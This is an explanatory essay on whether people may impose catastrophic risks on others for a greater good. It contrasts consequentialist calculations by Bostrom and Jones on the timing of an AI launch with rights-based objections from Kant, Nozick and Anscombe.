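# Inviolable Rights and the Greater Good: When May Some People Put Others at Risk of Catastrophe?

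## What the dispute is about

Moral philosophers disagree about whether a person may harm someone innocent to bring a larger good to others. Much of the debate has used cases in which everyone knows exactly who will die. The disagreement also applies to choices made without knowing who, if anyone, will die, such as whether to run an experiment, keep a weapon or release a technology that will probably help many people but might kill a great many. Some philosophers hold that such a choice depends only on weighing the expected benefits against the expected harms. Others hold that people have rights that a larger benefit to someone else does not cancel.

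### The surgeon

The best-known case grew out of a problem that the philosopher Philippa Foot raised in 1967. In *The Trolley Problem*, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) describes a brilliant transplant surgeon with five patients who will die today unless they get organs. Two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks him for his organs, and he sympathizes but refuses. Thomson asks whether the surgeon may cut him up anyway.

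Everyone Thomson asked said the surgeon may not operate. The numbers alone cannot explain this answer, because the same people gave the opposite answer in a case with the same numbers. In that case, a trolley driver whose brakes have failed is heading for five workmen and can steer onto a side track, where he will kill one. Everyone agreed that he may. Thomson's poll was informal, and the people she asked could all be wrong, but anyone who thinks the surgeon should operate needs to explain why their answer is mistaken. The surgeon case divides two large families of moral theory.

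Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right or wrong depends only on how good or bad its results are compared with those of the alternatives. To a consequentialist, for instance, a lie is right if it spares a dying man distress and has no other effect. Consequentialists differ over what makes results good. Some count only happiness, while others also count how fairly people share it. But if the surgeon's choice has no effects beyond one death and five rescues, the theory permits and even requires him to kill, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007). That condition is hard to meet in a real hospital, where the news might get out and patients might stay away.

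Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results. A deontologist may hold that a judge must not convict a man she knows to be innocent, even if the conviction would prevent a deadly riot. The deontologist can still care about preventing the riot, but denies that preventing it would make the conviction right.

The judge is under a constraint, which is a moral prohibition that holds even when breaking it would do more good. Constraints are odd, as one of Thomson's variations on the surgeon case shows. In it, the five patients are dying because the surgeon himself poisoned them, hoping to inherit their money, and he now repents. He will have killed five people if they die, but only one if he takes the young man's organs to save them. Thomson thinks he still may not operate. A constraint against killing is therefore different from the aim of minimizing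 killings, even one's own.

McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, do not count duties that come from special relationships as constraints, although these duties, such as a mother's duty to put her own child first, can also stand in the way of doing the most good. They also describe a disagreement among deontologists about whether constraints may be broken to avoid catastrophe. Absolutists hold that some constraints may never be broken, whatever is at stake. Catholic theologians, for instance, have long taught that deliberately killing someone innocent is always forbidden. Threshold deontologists disagree, and think people may break a constraint when that is the only way to avoid catastrophe.

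A constraint limits what the surgeon may do, while a right is the young man's own claim on how other people treat him, and anyone who ignores it wrongs him in particular. A homeowner, for example, has a right over her house. A stranger who walks in wrongs her, but a guest does not, because she waived the claim by inviting him. The right to life is the weightiest example, and *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal study of states' duties to regulate artificial intelligence, treats it as the core human right from which the others derive. Philosophers call people inviolable when it is wrong to sacrifice them for the benefit of others.

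### From certain death to a chance of death

The surgeon knows that the young man will die and that the five will live. People outside thought experiments rarely know so much, and principles that philosophers wrote for cases of certainty can be hard to extend to cases of risk. If it is always wrong to kill an innocent person, is it also wrong to do something that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing one? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* surveys this difficulty.

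The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, describes a case in which death is a risk rather than a certainty. You are in a taxi with your two closest family members, and a bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether to try to jump the gap. You work out that the jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% probability of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You decline, though Häggström remarks that you might say yes in a film.

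Risk here means the probability that something bad will happen, which is 1% in the taxi example. A risk imposition is an act that raises the probability that someone else will be harmed, whether or not harm follows. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still imposed a risk on every pedestrian he passed.

The usual tool for comparing risky options is expected value: the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up. In symbols, an option with possible outcomes of value v₁, v₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, has the expected value

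EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea with a doctor who has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will bring partial relief. One of drugs B and C is a complete cure and the other is fatal, but she cannot tell which is which. If partial relief has a value of 90, a complete cure 100 and death −100, then B and C each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A has 90. She should prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other two would work better.

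To compare five minutes with a life in the taxi example, we need a common unit, and one rough option is time. Suppose each person in the car has 40 years left, the average that the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes for people now alive (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026).

| Result of the jump | Probability | Value to each person | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car lands safely | 99% | +5 minutes | +4.95 minutes |
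| The car crashes | 1% | −40 years | about −146 days |

So each person gives up an expected 146 days to gain an expected five minutes. Even this comparison overstates the benefit of the jump, because it treats five minutes of waiting at a bridge as five minutes of not being alive. The expected loss would equal the expected gain only if the probability of a crash fell to about one in four million.

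Consequentialists and deontologists agree about this case. A consequentialist objects to the jump because its expected harm outweighs its expected benefit, and a deontologist can add that the passengers have refused. The two sides disagree once the jump would do more good. Suppose the taxi is carrying donated organs to a hospital, where five patients will die if the organs arrive five minutes late. The passengers still refuse. There are four people in the car, including the driver, so the jump would cause 0.04 expected deaths and save 4.95 expected lives, a ratio of more than a hundred to one, compared with only five to one for the surgeon. The dispute is over whether the driver who jumps does to his passengers what the surgeon does to the young man, on a smaller scale, or whether a 1% chance of death is a different kind of thing from death, one that a good enough cause can justify.

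A deontologist cannot rule out every risk of killing someone. Driving a friend to the airport carries some chance of hitting a pedestrian, and hardly anyone thinks it wrong. Häggström himself would not object to a traffic maneuver with a 10⁻³⁰ probability of a fatal accident, which is far below the risk he runs whenever he crosses a street. If the constraint on killing applies to risks at all, it starts to apply somewhere between that probability and certainty, when the risk becomes serious enough.

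### Three questions

Arguments about dangerous technology often run together three questions that can have different answers:

- May one harm an innocent person for the greater good?
- May one *risk* harming an innocent person for the greater good?
- May one take such a risk with everybody at once?

In February 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell criticized governments for allowing private companies to "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", as Fortune (2026) reported. The image is effective partly because it raises all three questions at once. The people threatened are innocent, the gun will probably not fire, and the whole human species is at risk.

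A person can consistently forbid the surgeon to operate, approve of ordinary driving, and refuse any gamble with the species. A consequentialist will approach all three questions by the same method, using different probabilities and stakes. She may well find the gamble with the species the worst of the three, but only because so much is at stake. A deontologist needs further arguments, because a constraint on killing does not by itself yield a constraint on risking death. Nor does permission to drive down a residential street, in a society where nearly everyone gains from being able to drive, amount to permission to risk everyone's life on a single gamble.

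A gamble with all of humanity is in one respect easier to defend than what the surgeon does, because the people it endangers may also gain from it. So someone who objects to the surgeon need not object even more strongly to the gamble.

### When everyone bears the risk

Until recently, the question of putting everybody at risk at once rarely arose in practice, though before the Trinity nuclear test of 1945 physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems do what people intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that he considered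 the risk from current models low but was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and proposes instead a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The operation may kill him, but without it he will die before long anyway, and if it succeeds he gains years of better health. Some 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent many such deaths. If so, AI might save the same people it endangers. By contrast, the young man had nothing to gain from the surgeon's operation, and the taxi passengers stood to gain only five minutes.

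Häggström lists three ways in which releasing advanced AI differs from jumping the bridge: nobody knows the probability of disaster, the stakes are vastly greater, and nobody has asked the people at risk. He thinks all three call for more restraint than the taxi driver owes his passengers. It is less clear than he suggests that greater stakes do so, because the possible benefits grow along with the possible losses, and Bostrom's whole case depends on how large the benefits could be.

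The surgical comparison has its own weakness, because humanity is not a single patient. An eighty-year-old with a failing heart risks a few years for the chance of many more, but a healthy child risks nearly a whole life and might have lived to see a safer version of the same technology. A gamble can raise the average person's prospects while making some people's worse, and for those people it again comes uncomfortably close to the surgeon's case.

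The heart patient can also refuse the operation. Someone who thinks an airline is unsafe can take the train, and even the taxi driver asks before he jumps. By Häggström's reckoning, Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a dangerous model might threaten. But asking them would not let those who said no avoid the risk if the project went ahead. If an experiment might ignite the atmosphere, the people who voted against it face the same danger as everyone else. Either a single refusal stops the project for everyone, or the project goes ahead despite someone's refusal. Häggström accepts, in *Full speed ahead!*, that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a blanket prohibition.

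A risk to everyone at once also differs from separate risks to each person, even when the expected number of deaths is the same. Häggström imagines an AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected toll is 8,000 deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". A medicine taken by eight billion people, each with a separate one-in-a-million chance of dying from it, would have the same expected toll and pose the same risk to each person. But the medicine would almost certainly kill about 8,000 people, while the AI model would almost certainly kill no one but might kill everyone. Somebody who cares only about expected deaths must rank the two equally. Häggström gives the expected toll serious weight but doesn't let it settle the matter alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads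 to notorious puzzles. In Pascal's Wager, for example, the prospect of an infinite reward makes belief in God the better bet however unlikely God's existence may be.

Doctors can also measure the medicine's risk after the first deaths and withdraw the drug, but nobody can estimate how likely human extinction is by counting past cases. Any probability used in the calculation has to come from theory, indirect evidence or judgment.

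The families of the medicine's victims can also sue. Everyday risks are tolerable largely because whoever causes an injury has to pay for it, and the prospect of paying gives people a reason to be careful. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), calls extinction "practically non-compensable", since nobody would be left to bring a claim. He says the same of any disaster severe enough to stop the courts from working. Whoever destroys the world dies too, but Weil points out that people give their own death much less weight than they should give eight billion deaths. One proposal, in a blog post from the legal research organization LawAI, is for courts to punish near misses by awarding extra damages when a smaller accident could have been an uninsurable one, but this works only if a smaller accident happens first.

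## The consequentialist case for weighing benefits against risk

Consequentialists think moral judgment, like the legal system, tends to overlook people who die because a benefit was delayed or withheld. Hardly anyone sues over a good medicine that reached the market a year late, and the families of those who died waiting rarely learn that it would have saved them. Suppose a new drug would save 10,000 people a year and kill 100 others through a side effect that doctors cannot predict. A regulator who bans it to protect the 100 leaves 10,000 equally innocent people to die.

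On this view, nobody can follow the advice "never put innocent people at risk", because every option, including doing nothing, puts someone at risk. The regulator's choice will lead to one death toll or the other whether or not she compares them, and if she refuses to count, she ignores some of the victims. Deontologists answer that she would cause the first set of deaths but only fail to prevent the second. A consequentialist gives that difference no weight of its own.

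In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the writer Decker takes this reasoning nearly to its limit. Because everyone dies anyway, he describes extinction as "simply the shuffling up of deaths which were already going to happen", and he would accept a substantial risk of it for the chance that AI ends death from aging. Taken alone, this argument would also excuse murder, which only brings forward a death that was going to happen. A murder victim loses the years in between, and a serious calculation has to count them.

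Decker also thinks a deontologist cannot object to the gamble without hypocrisy, since everyday acts such as driving endanger others too. He says that anyone who argues about how large a risk is too large has adopted consequentialism. This doesn't follow, because a deontologist who objects only to serious risks can still deny that benefits to someone else determine which risks are allowed.

### Bostrom's calculation

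Bostrom does count the years of life at stake. His paper is partly a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He answers that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies. He cites 170,000 deaths a day, which add up to about 62 million a year, so in his view humanity, like his heart patient, has no safe option.

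The paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts gains and losses to people who exist or will exist anyway, but not the value of creating new people. The model covers people alive today, who have an average of 40 years left to live. Bostrom supposes that a superintelligence that does what people want would cure aging, so that everyone would face a yearly risk of death of about 0.07%, the same as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country today. At that risk, people would live about another 1,400 years on average.

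Now let x be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once. Launching raises average life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever x is below about 97%. At that limit, 97 chances in 100 of immediate death exactly cancel three chances in 100 of living 35 times as long.

The general version uses hazard rates, meaning yearly probabilities of death. Let m₀ be the hazard without superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the hazard after a successful launch (1/1,400). Let q₀ and q₁ stand for how good a year of life is before and after. Launching then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

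x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

The fraction is the value of the life people have now divided by the value of the life they might get. If the life they might get is enormously valuable, the fraction is close to zero and almost any risk satisfies the condition. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would become (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33%.

| Quality of life after launch | Limit on x with 1,400 years to live | Limit on x with 60 years to live |
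|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

Bostrom's figure of a 97% risk of extinction marks the point at which one quantity, average life expectancy, stops rising. He does not conclude that such a risk is acceptable, and he has warned that reading the figure that way would be highly misleading. The paper also states that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

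Bostrom writes that few people would accept a coin flip in which heads doubles their remaining life and tails kills them on the spot. Measured by expected years of life, that bet is exactly fair, and adding one extra year for heads would make it a good one. If people are right to refuse it even then, years of life cannot all be worth the same.

Using an average has a second problem. In a footnote, Bostrom lets x stand for either the chance that everybody dies or the expected fraction of people who die. The formula therefore gives the same answer for two different plans. One carries a 96% risk of killing all eight billion people. The other is certain to kill 96% of them, chosen by lottery, and gives the remaining 320 million about 1,400 years each. Both raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56. Almost everybody would call the second plan mass murder, but it leaves survivors who could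 have descendants, so a person who cares at all about later generations should think the first plan is worse.

Bostrom has two replies. The first is that the lottery would leave people with very unequal lives, which many regard as bad in itself. The second is that there may be reasons to treat killing a random group differently from allowing technology to progress, even if the results are equally good. A consequentialist can use the first reply by counting inequality among the bad results, but cannot use the second, because it makes the verdict depend on something other than results.

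Under the formula, the acceptable risk also depends on age. If a successful launch offered 1,400 years of life, a child who can expect 70 more years and an old man who can expect eight would both gain from a launch at a 90% risk. If it offered only 20 extra years, the highest acceptable risk would be 22% for the child and 71% for the old man. Bostrom accepts that these interests conflict. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and so should want an earlier launch, and he thinks a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore move faster.

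### How long to wait

Never launching is rarely the only alternative to launching now. The heart patient might wait for a better surgeon, and AI developers might wait until researchers have made the technology safer. Bostrom models this by letting the risk fall by a fixed percentage each year. Let p be the risk at a given moment and r the rate at which it is falling. His solution amounts to a rule: keep waiting as long as

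r × p + m₁ > m₀ × (1 − p)

The left side is the gain from delaying the launch by a year, which is a lower risk of dying at the launch plus a very small term for the year of ordinary life. The right side is the loss from the delay, which is the chance that someone who would have survived the launch dies during that year.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its current level each year, so that r is about 0.105. The left side is then about 5.3% and the right side about 1.3%, so waiting is better. The two sides become equal after 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to 19%. So a person who would accept a 97% risk rather than never launch should refuse any risk above 19% if they can wait while the technology gets safer.

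The best wait is shorter when safety progress is either very fast or very slow. If safety never improves, waiting does not reduce the risk. If the risk halves every year, it soon becomes low enough to launch. Starting from 50%, the best launch comes after 3.9 years, at a risk of about 3%. Long waits are best when the risk starts high and falls slowly. With a starting risk of 99% that falls by 1% a year, the best wait is 35.5 years.

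Bostrom then drops the assumption that all years count equally. He applies a discount rate of 3%, so a year of life 23 years from now is worth about half as much as a year today. He also tries diminishing returns, where each additional year of life adds less value than the one before, and takes the rate of decline from health economics studies. In the table below, the limits in the second column follow from his formulas, and the waits are his results for a risk that falls by 10% a year.

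| Assumptions | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| The same, with diminishing returns | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

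The 97% figure therefore depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as highly as one next year. An ordinary discount rate cuts it by more than half. The waiting times change much less, as Bostrom reasonably stresses.

They are less stable if the death rate changes. In the model, 2.5% of people die every year from the start, which gives them an average of 40 more years. But the actual 62 million deaths a year are only about 0.8% of eight billion people, because most people alive are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. Consider a launch with a 10% risk that is falling by one percentage point a year. The model's rule is to launch at once. At the actual death rate, about 56 million people who would have survived the launch would die during a year's delay, but the lower risk would save an expected 80 million. Waiting is therefore better, at least for the first few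 years, until the people now alive grow older and die at a higher rate.

A more detailed version of the model separates the time before anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, from a pause between building it and releasing it. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. His slogan for building AGI quickly and then pausing is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI is ten years away, the starting risk is 20%, and safety improves by 5% a year until the system is built. If AGI could be built immediately, the best plan would be to build it and then pause for 1.3 years, releasing it 8.7 years ahead of schedule.

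The slogan relies on Bostrom's guess that safety work speeds up sharply once the system is available. In that scenario, he assumes the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months. The slogan also relies on developers stopping when they have reason to. Bostrom adds safety tests to the model, and the system's chance of failing each test equals its actual risk. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cut the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%, but only because the people in charge act on the results.

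Bostrom also weighs the harm a badly designed pause could do. It might drive AI development into secret military projects, let computing power build up so that progress is explosive when the pause ends, or become permanent by accident. A consequentialist can fairly raise these points, but Bostrom gives no probabilities for them, and a hurried launch could go wrong in just as many ways.

### The same method with money

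The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, first weighs the danger against higher living standards, leaving longer life aside. Suppose AI makes consumption, the value of what people buy and use, grow by g a year, while each year of running it carries a probability δ of human extinction. Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States, where a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

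δ × v < g

As people get richer, v rises, because they have better lives to lose and gain less from additional money, so at some point the growth is no longer worth the danger.

Jones considers growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, so society should stop running the AI when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how quickly the wellbeing from extra consumption diminishes. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, the AI should run for 40 years. People end up 55 times richer if they survive, and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. If wellbeing levels off faster, as many economists assume, the AI should run for only four and a half years. Consumption then rises by 57%, and the total risk is 4%.

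When Jones doubles the yearly risk to 2%, the expected loss is 0.02 × 6 = 12% of a year's consumption. This exceeds the 10% gain, so the AI should not run. The same people who would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction at the lower yearly risk would refuse to run the AI at all at the higher one. Jones describes both risk figures as made up for illustration, and nobody can currently estimate the real risk precisely enough to tell 1% from 2%.

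He finds one exception to the more cautious results. If AI also makes people live longer, large risks become worth taking again, because the benefit and the possible loss are then both years of life. Extra years lose their value more slowly than extra money, which eventually adds little to a life. Much of Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that AI will defeat aging, and an AI that only made everyone rich would justify far less risk.

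People also differ in their attitudes to risk. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, quotes Jones as worrying that the entrepreneurs building AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. His model suggests that poor people have more reason to take the gamble than rich people, because extra consumption is worth more to them.

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) turned from whether to run the risk to how much to pay to reduce it. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. At that value, Jones points out, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual output per person. During the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a death risk of about 0.3%.

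Jones's main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, half of which safety measures could remove. Society should then spend 15.8% of its output on those measures every year, even if it cares only about people now alive. Counting one future generation of the same size raises the figure to 29.5%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, and the right amount averaged 8.1% of output. In a third of them it was zero, because the risk was tiny or the safety measures barely worked. Even so, a consequentialist who thinks the risk is worth taking should also spend heavily to reduce it.

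### Counting people who do not exist yet

Häggström's example from the previous section, an AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, has an expected toll of 8,000 people if only the living count. Longtermists hold that the effects of present choices on the far future matter enormously, and many of them also count the people who would otherwise have lived. Bostrom used to be the best-known author of such calculations. Häggström recalls his claim of 2013 that reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. The claim implies about 10¹⁶ future people, or ten million billion. On that assumption, the one-in-a-million risk has an expected cost of

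10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives

That is ten billion, more than the number of people alive. The AI model would be unacceptable even if it were certain to save everyone on Earth from death tomorrow, as long as humanity would otherwise carry on.

The change is just as large for the question of delay, even though the method and the facts about AI stay the same. If a one-year delay leads to 62 million deaths and only living people count, it must lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to be worthwhile. If 10¹⁶ future people count too, lowering the risk by about six in a billion is enough.

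Few people would accept that second answer. The philosophers Shulman and Thornley object that the longtermist argument implies humanity should reduce the risk of existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's future, even if this requires extreme sacrifices from the present generation. Democratic governments therefore cannot base policy on it. Shulman and Thornley think governments don't need the argument, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's second paper reaches the same conclusion. But ordinary cost-benefit analysis might also support a gamble that a longtermist would forbid, if the people now alive stood to gain enough.

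The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has questioned whether the longtermist calculation applies to AI. An asteroid that killed everyone would destroy all the value of the future, because it would leave an empty planet. An AI that killed everyone would survive them, and it might build a civilization, spread to other stars and fill them with minds that enjoy their existence. A strict utilitarian, who cares about the total amount of wellbeing regardless of whose it is, should not mind whether those minds are human. In that case, the value of the 10¹⁶ future lives would not be lost, and the main victims of the disaster would be the eight billion people alive at the time.

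Barnett agrees that an AI catastrophe would be terrible for people alive today. But once the future is left out of the calculation, only their interests remain, and they also stand to gain from AI that cures disease and aging. He thinks they have reason to want delay if the risk is high, say above 50%, and faster progress if it is below about 15%. In his view, the usual argument for delay relies on an unstated preference for the human species.

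The argument is valid against anyone who counts total wellbeing and believes that AI successors would have as much of it as humans. The second condition is weak because nobody knows whether such machines would feel anything. If a future run by AI has even a 1% chance of being worthless, and would otherwise be exactly as good as a human one, then a one-in-a-million risk of extinction still means an expected loss of 100 million future lives. Barnett answers that an AI civilization might also be far better than a human one. That may be true, but it is a reason to find out first. Humanity can still create such successors later, once it knows whether they would be conscious, but it cannot correct its mistake after dying out.

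*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, treats this way of thinking as dangerous. It criticizes total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize the sum of wellbeing across all beings that can feel. If AI systems could turn electricity into happiness more efficiently than people turn food into it, the theory would favor giving them the resources. The essay cites a paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman on such digital minds, which describes a compromise that gives the machines 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%.

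The essay argues that such ideas are common among people who build AI. It cites an estimate by the researcher Andrew Critch that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior. It also lists senior staff with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. The essay calls the influence of utilitarianism an "insider threat" that the government may one day have to block.

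This is weak evidence about what AI companies will do. Critch's figure is one man's estimate, ties to a movement do not show what a person would do in a crisis, and the essay acknowledges that perhaps none of the people it names want humans to die out. The essay makes a stronger case that the theory can be dangerous even if nobody wants extinction. A utilitarian who had to choose between guaranteed human survival and a chance of vastly more wellbeing might well take the chance. But utilitarians who count future people have also made the most extreme argument for caution in this debate. The theory leads to recklessness only when combined with the claim that machines could replace those people with no loss.

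AI Frontiers offers an alternative called Eigenism, which still weighs benefits against risks but holds that each person should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. This protects humans from being replaced by AIs they have little connection to, but it would also let an engineer care less about people on another continent than about his neighbors, which is awkward in a decision that could kill both.

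### What people want

Häggström has long admired Bostrom's work, but the 2026 paper dismayed him. His main complaint is that it counts only years of life, weighted by how pleasant they are, while people care about much else. Suppose you asked an ordinary person what risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects she would think the question crazy and wouldn't accept even a 1% risk.

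Häggström considers it paternalistic to reply that she is confused and that on reflection she would want what the model recommends. He does not oppose all paternalism, but he does oppose pursuing very long lives for people at a 95% risk that everybody dies. He is also troubled that Bostrom does not discuss consent.

Häggström reports no survey, and his guess about what people would say may be wrong. Decker makes the opposite guess, that everyone alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. The answer probably depends on how the question is worded, and very likely on the respondent's age and health. But a consequentialist who thinks that good results consist in people getting what they want has to find out what they want, and cannot settle the matter by adding up years of life.

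Häggström's other objection is that the model leaves out concern for future generations, even though the people who have this concern exist now. Bostrom does discuss concern for others, but suggests that it roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, while the young may want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents. That discussion covers only people who are already alive. Häggström cares about people who will live later, and he thinks most people do too.

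Even a modest wish for humanity to continue makes a large difference. Suppose the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. By Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is 32% and average life expectancy is about 774 years. Now suppose that people would give up a tenth of that life expectancy to make humanity more likely to survive. They could then wait about 22 years and launch at a risk of 16%, half as high.

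Bostrom had also planned to study the question from the standpoint of future generations, but left that for later work, which he says may never get done. He acknowledges that any overall judgment would have to include factors the paper omits. Häggström finds this too convenient, because it lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion after publishing the calculation that leads to it. Philosophers often, and legitimately, work out what follows from a view they do not fully hold. But the surgery comparison sounds like a verdict on AI as a whole, even though it covers only what the patient stands to gain and leaves out anyone who might come after him.

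### Which inputs drive the disagreement

The probability of disaster often matters less in these calculations than the public attention it gets would suggest. Hubinger gave 10% as a minimum. If only living people count, and all years count equally, launching at that risk is better than never launching if success would raise average remaining life from 40 years to at least about 44.5. Nearly any serious medical benefit would be enough. For people who accept those premises, the main question is when to launch, and the answer depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk and how many people die in the meantime.

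The acceptable risk also depends on what else could save people from aging. Bostrom's model treats superintelligence as the way to escape it, and he considers other medical progress mainly as a variation. But he notes that if people became confident that medicine would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI. Fewer people would then die during that wait than would die during a ten-year delay at present. The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as a few people using AI to rule everyone else forever, and the possibility that only the rich would benefit from success. Each of these possibilities would lower the acceptable risk, and nobody has a good estimate of how likely they are.

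The largest difference comes from who counts. Dividing the estimated risk by ten makes the expected loss ten times smaller, while counting 10¹⁶ future people makes it more than a million times larger, unless AI successors would be just as good. No experiment can show whether a person who never exists has lost anything. Two consequentialists can therefore agree about every probability, yet one may want to launch this year while the other is willing to wait for generations.

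## The case for rights that may not be traded away

Bostrom and Jones reach different conclusions about how much risk is worth taking, but both let a large enough benefit outweigh anyone's death. Their formulas give the same answer whether or not the people who gain are the people who die. Defenders of rights object to ignoring this distinction, and better estimates of the risks and benefits would not resolve their objection.

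### Persons as ends

The best-known source of the objection is Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Under Kant's formula of humanity, we must treat every person, ourselves included, always as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" matters because a patient also uses a surgeon as a means to get well, and the surgeon uses the patient as a means to earn a living. Neither wrongs the other, because both have agreed and both have purposes of their own. But the surgeon who cuts up the young man after he refuses uses him merely as a means. Kant also distinguished price from dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by something else of equal value, but a person has dignity, so nothing counts as a fair exchange for him.

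The ban on using people would explain why the people Thomson asked judged the surgeon and the trolley driver differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple test for whether a plan uses someone, which is whether it would still work without that person. The surgeon's plan fails without the young man's organs, but the driver's plan works just as well if the side track is empty, so he does not use the workman he kills. By the same test, if a new technology went wrong and killed a million bystanders, its makers would not have used them, since the benefits never depended on their being there. A right that protects people from dangerous projects therefore has to forbid more than using people.

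The American philosopher Robert Nozick defended a broader right in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He held that nobody may harm people without their consent, apart from special cases such as self-defense. He called rights of this kind side constraints, because they limit how people may pursue their goals and are not themselves goals. *Personal Sovereignty and Our Moral Rights to Non-Interference* (Burri 2016) explains that, under these constraints, a person first rules out every act that would infringe someone else's rights and then chooses among the rest. The good that a ruled-out act would have done does not count in that choice.

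One could also try to respect rights by minimizing violations of them. Nozick called this a utilitarianism of rights and rejected it. It would require the police to frame an innocent man if that would calm a mob about to murder several people.

Nozick based his argument on the "separateness of persons". People put up with pain at the dentist's to avoid worse pain later, which makes sense because the same person suffers and benefits. Nozick thought it a mistake to reason about society in this way, because there is no larger being that suffers when one person dies and benefits when five survive. There are only different people, each with one life. Essential Scholars (2022), a series of introductions to major thinkers, traces Nozick's constraints to the human capacity to shape a life by a plan of one's own. Bostrom's heart patient is like the dental patient because the same person bears the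 burden and stands to benefit. In humanity as a whole, the burden and the benefit can fall on different people.

*Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), a chapter on this argument, accuses Nozick of an illicit slide from "to some extent" to "entirely". The charge seems fair. Because people are separate, saving five strangers cannot compensate the young man for his death, but it does not follow that no benefit to others, however large, could justify killing him. The five patients are separate people too, each about to lose the only life he has. Nozick left open whether one may violate side constraints to prevent "catastrophic moral horror", a question he wrote that he hoped largely to avoid.

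### Hiroshima

In 1956 the University of Oxford, where Elizabeth Anscombe taught philosophy, gave an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who as American president had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The two bombs killed well over 100,000 people. Anscombe opposed the degree and explained why in a privately printed pamphlet, *Mr. Truman’s Degree* (1956). "Choosing to kill the innocent as a means to your ends is always murder", she wrote, and she meant each term strictly.

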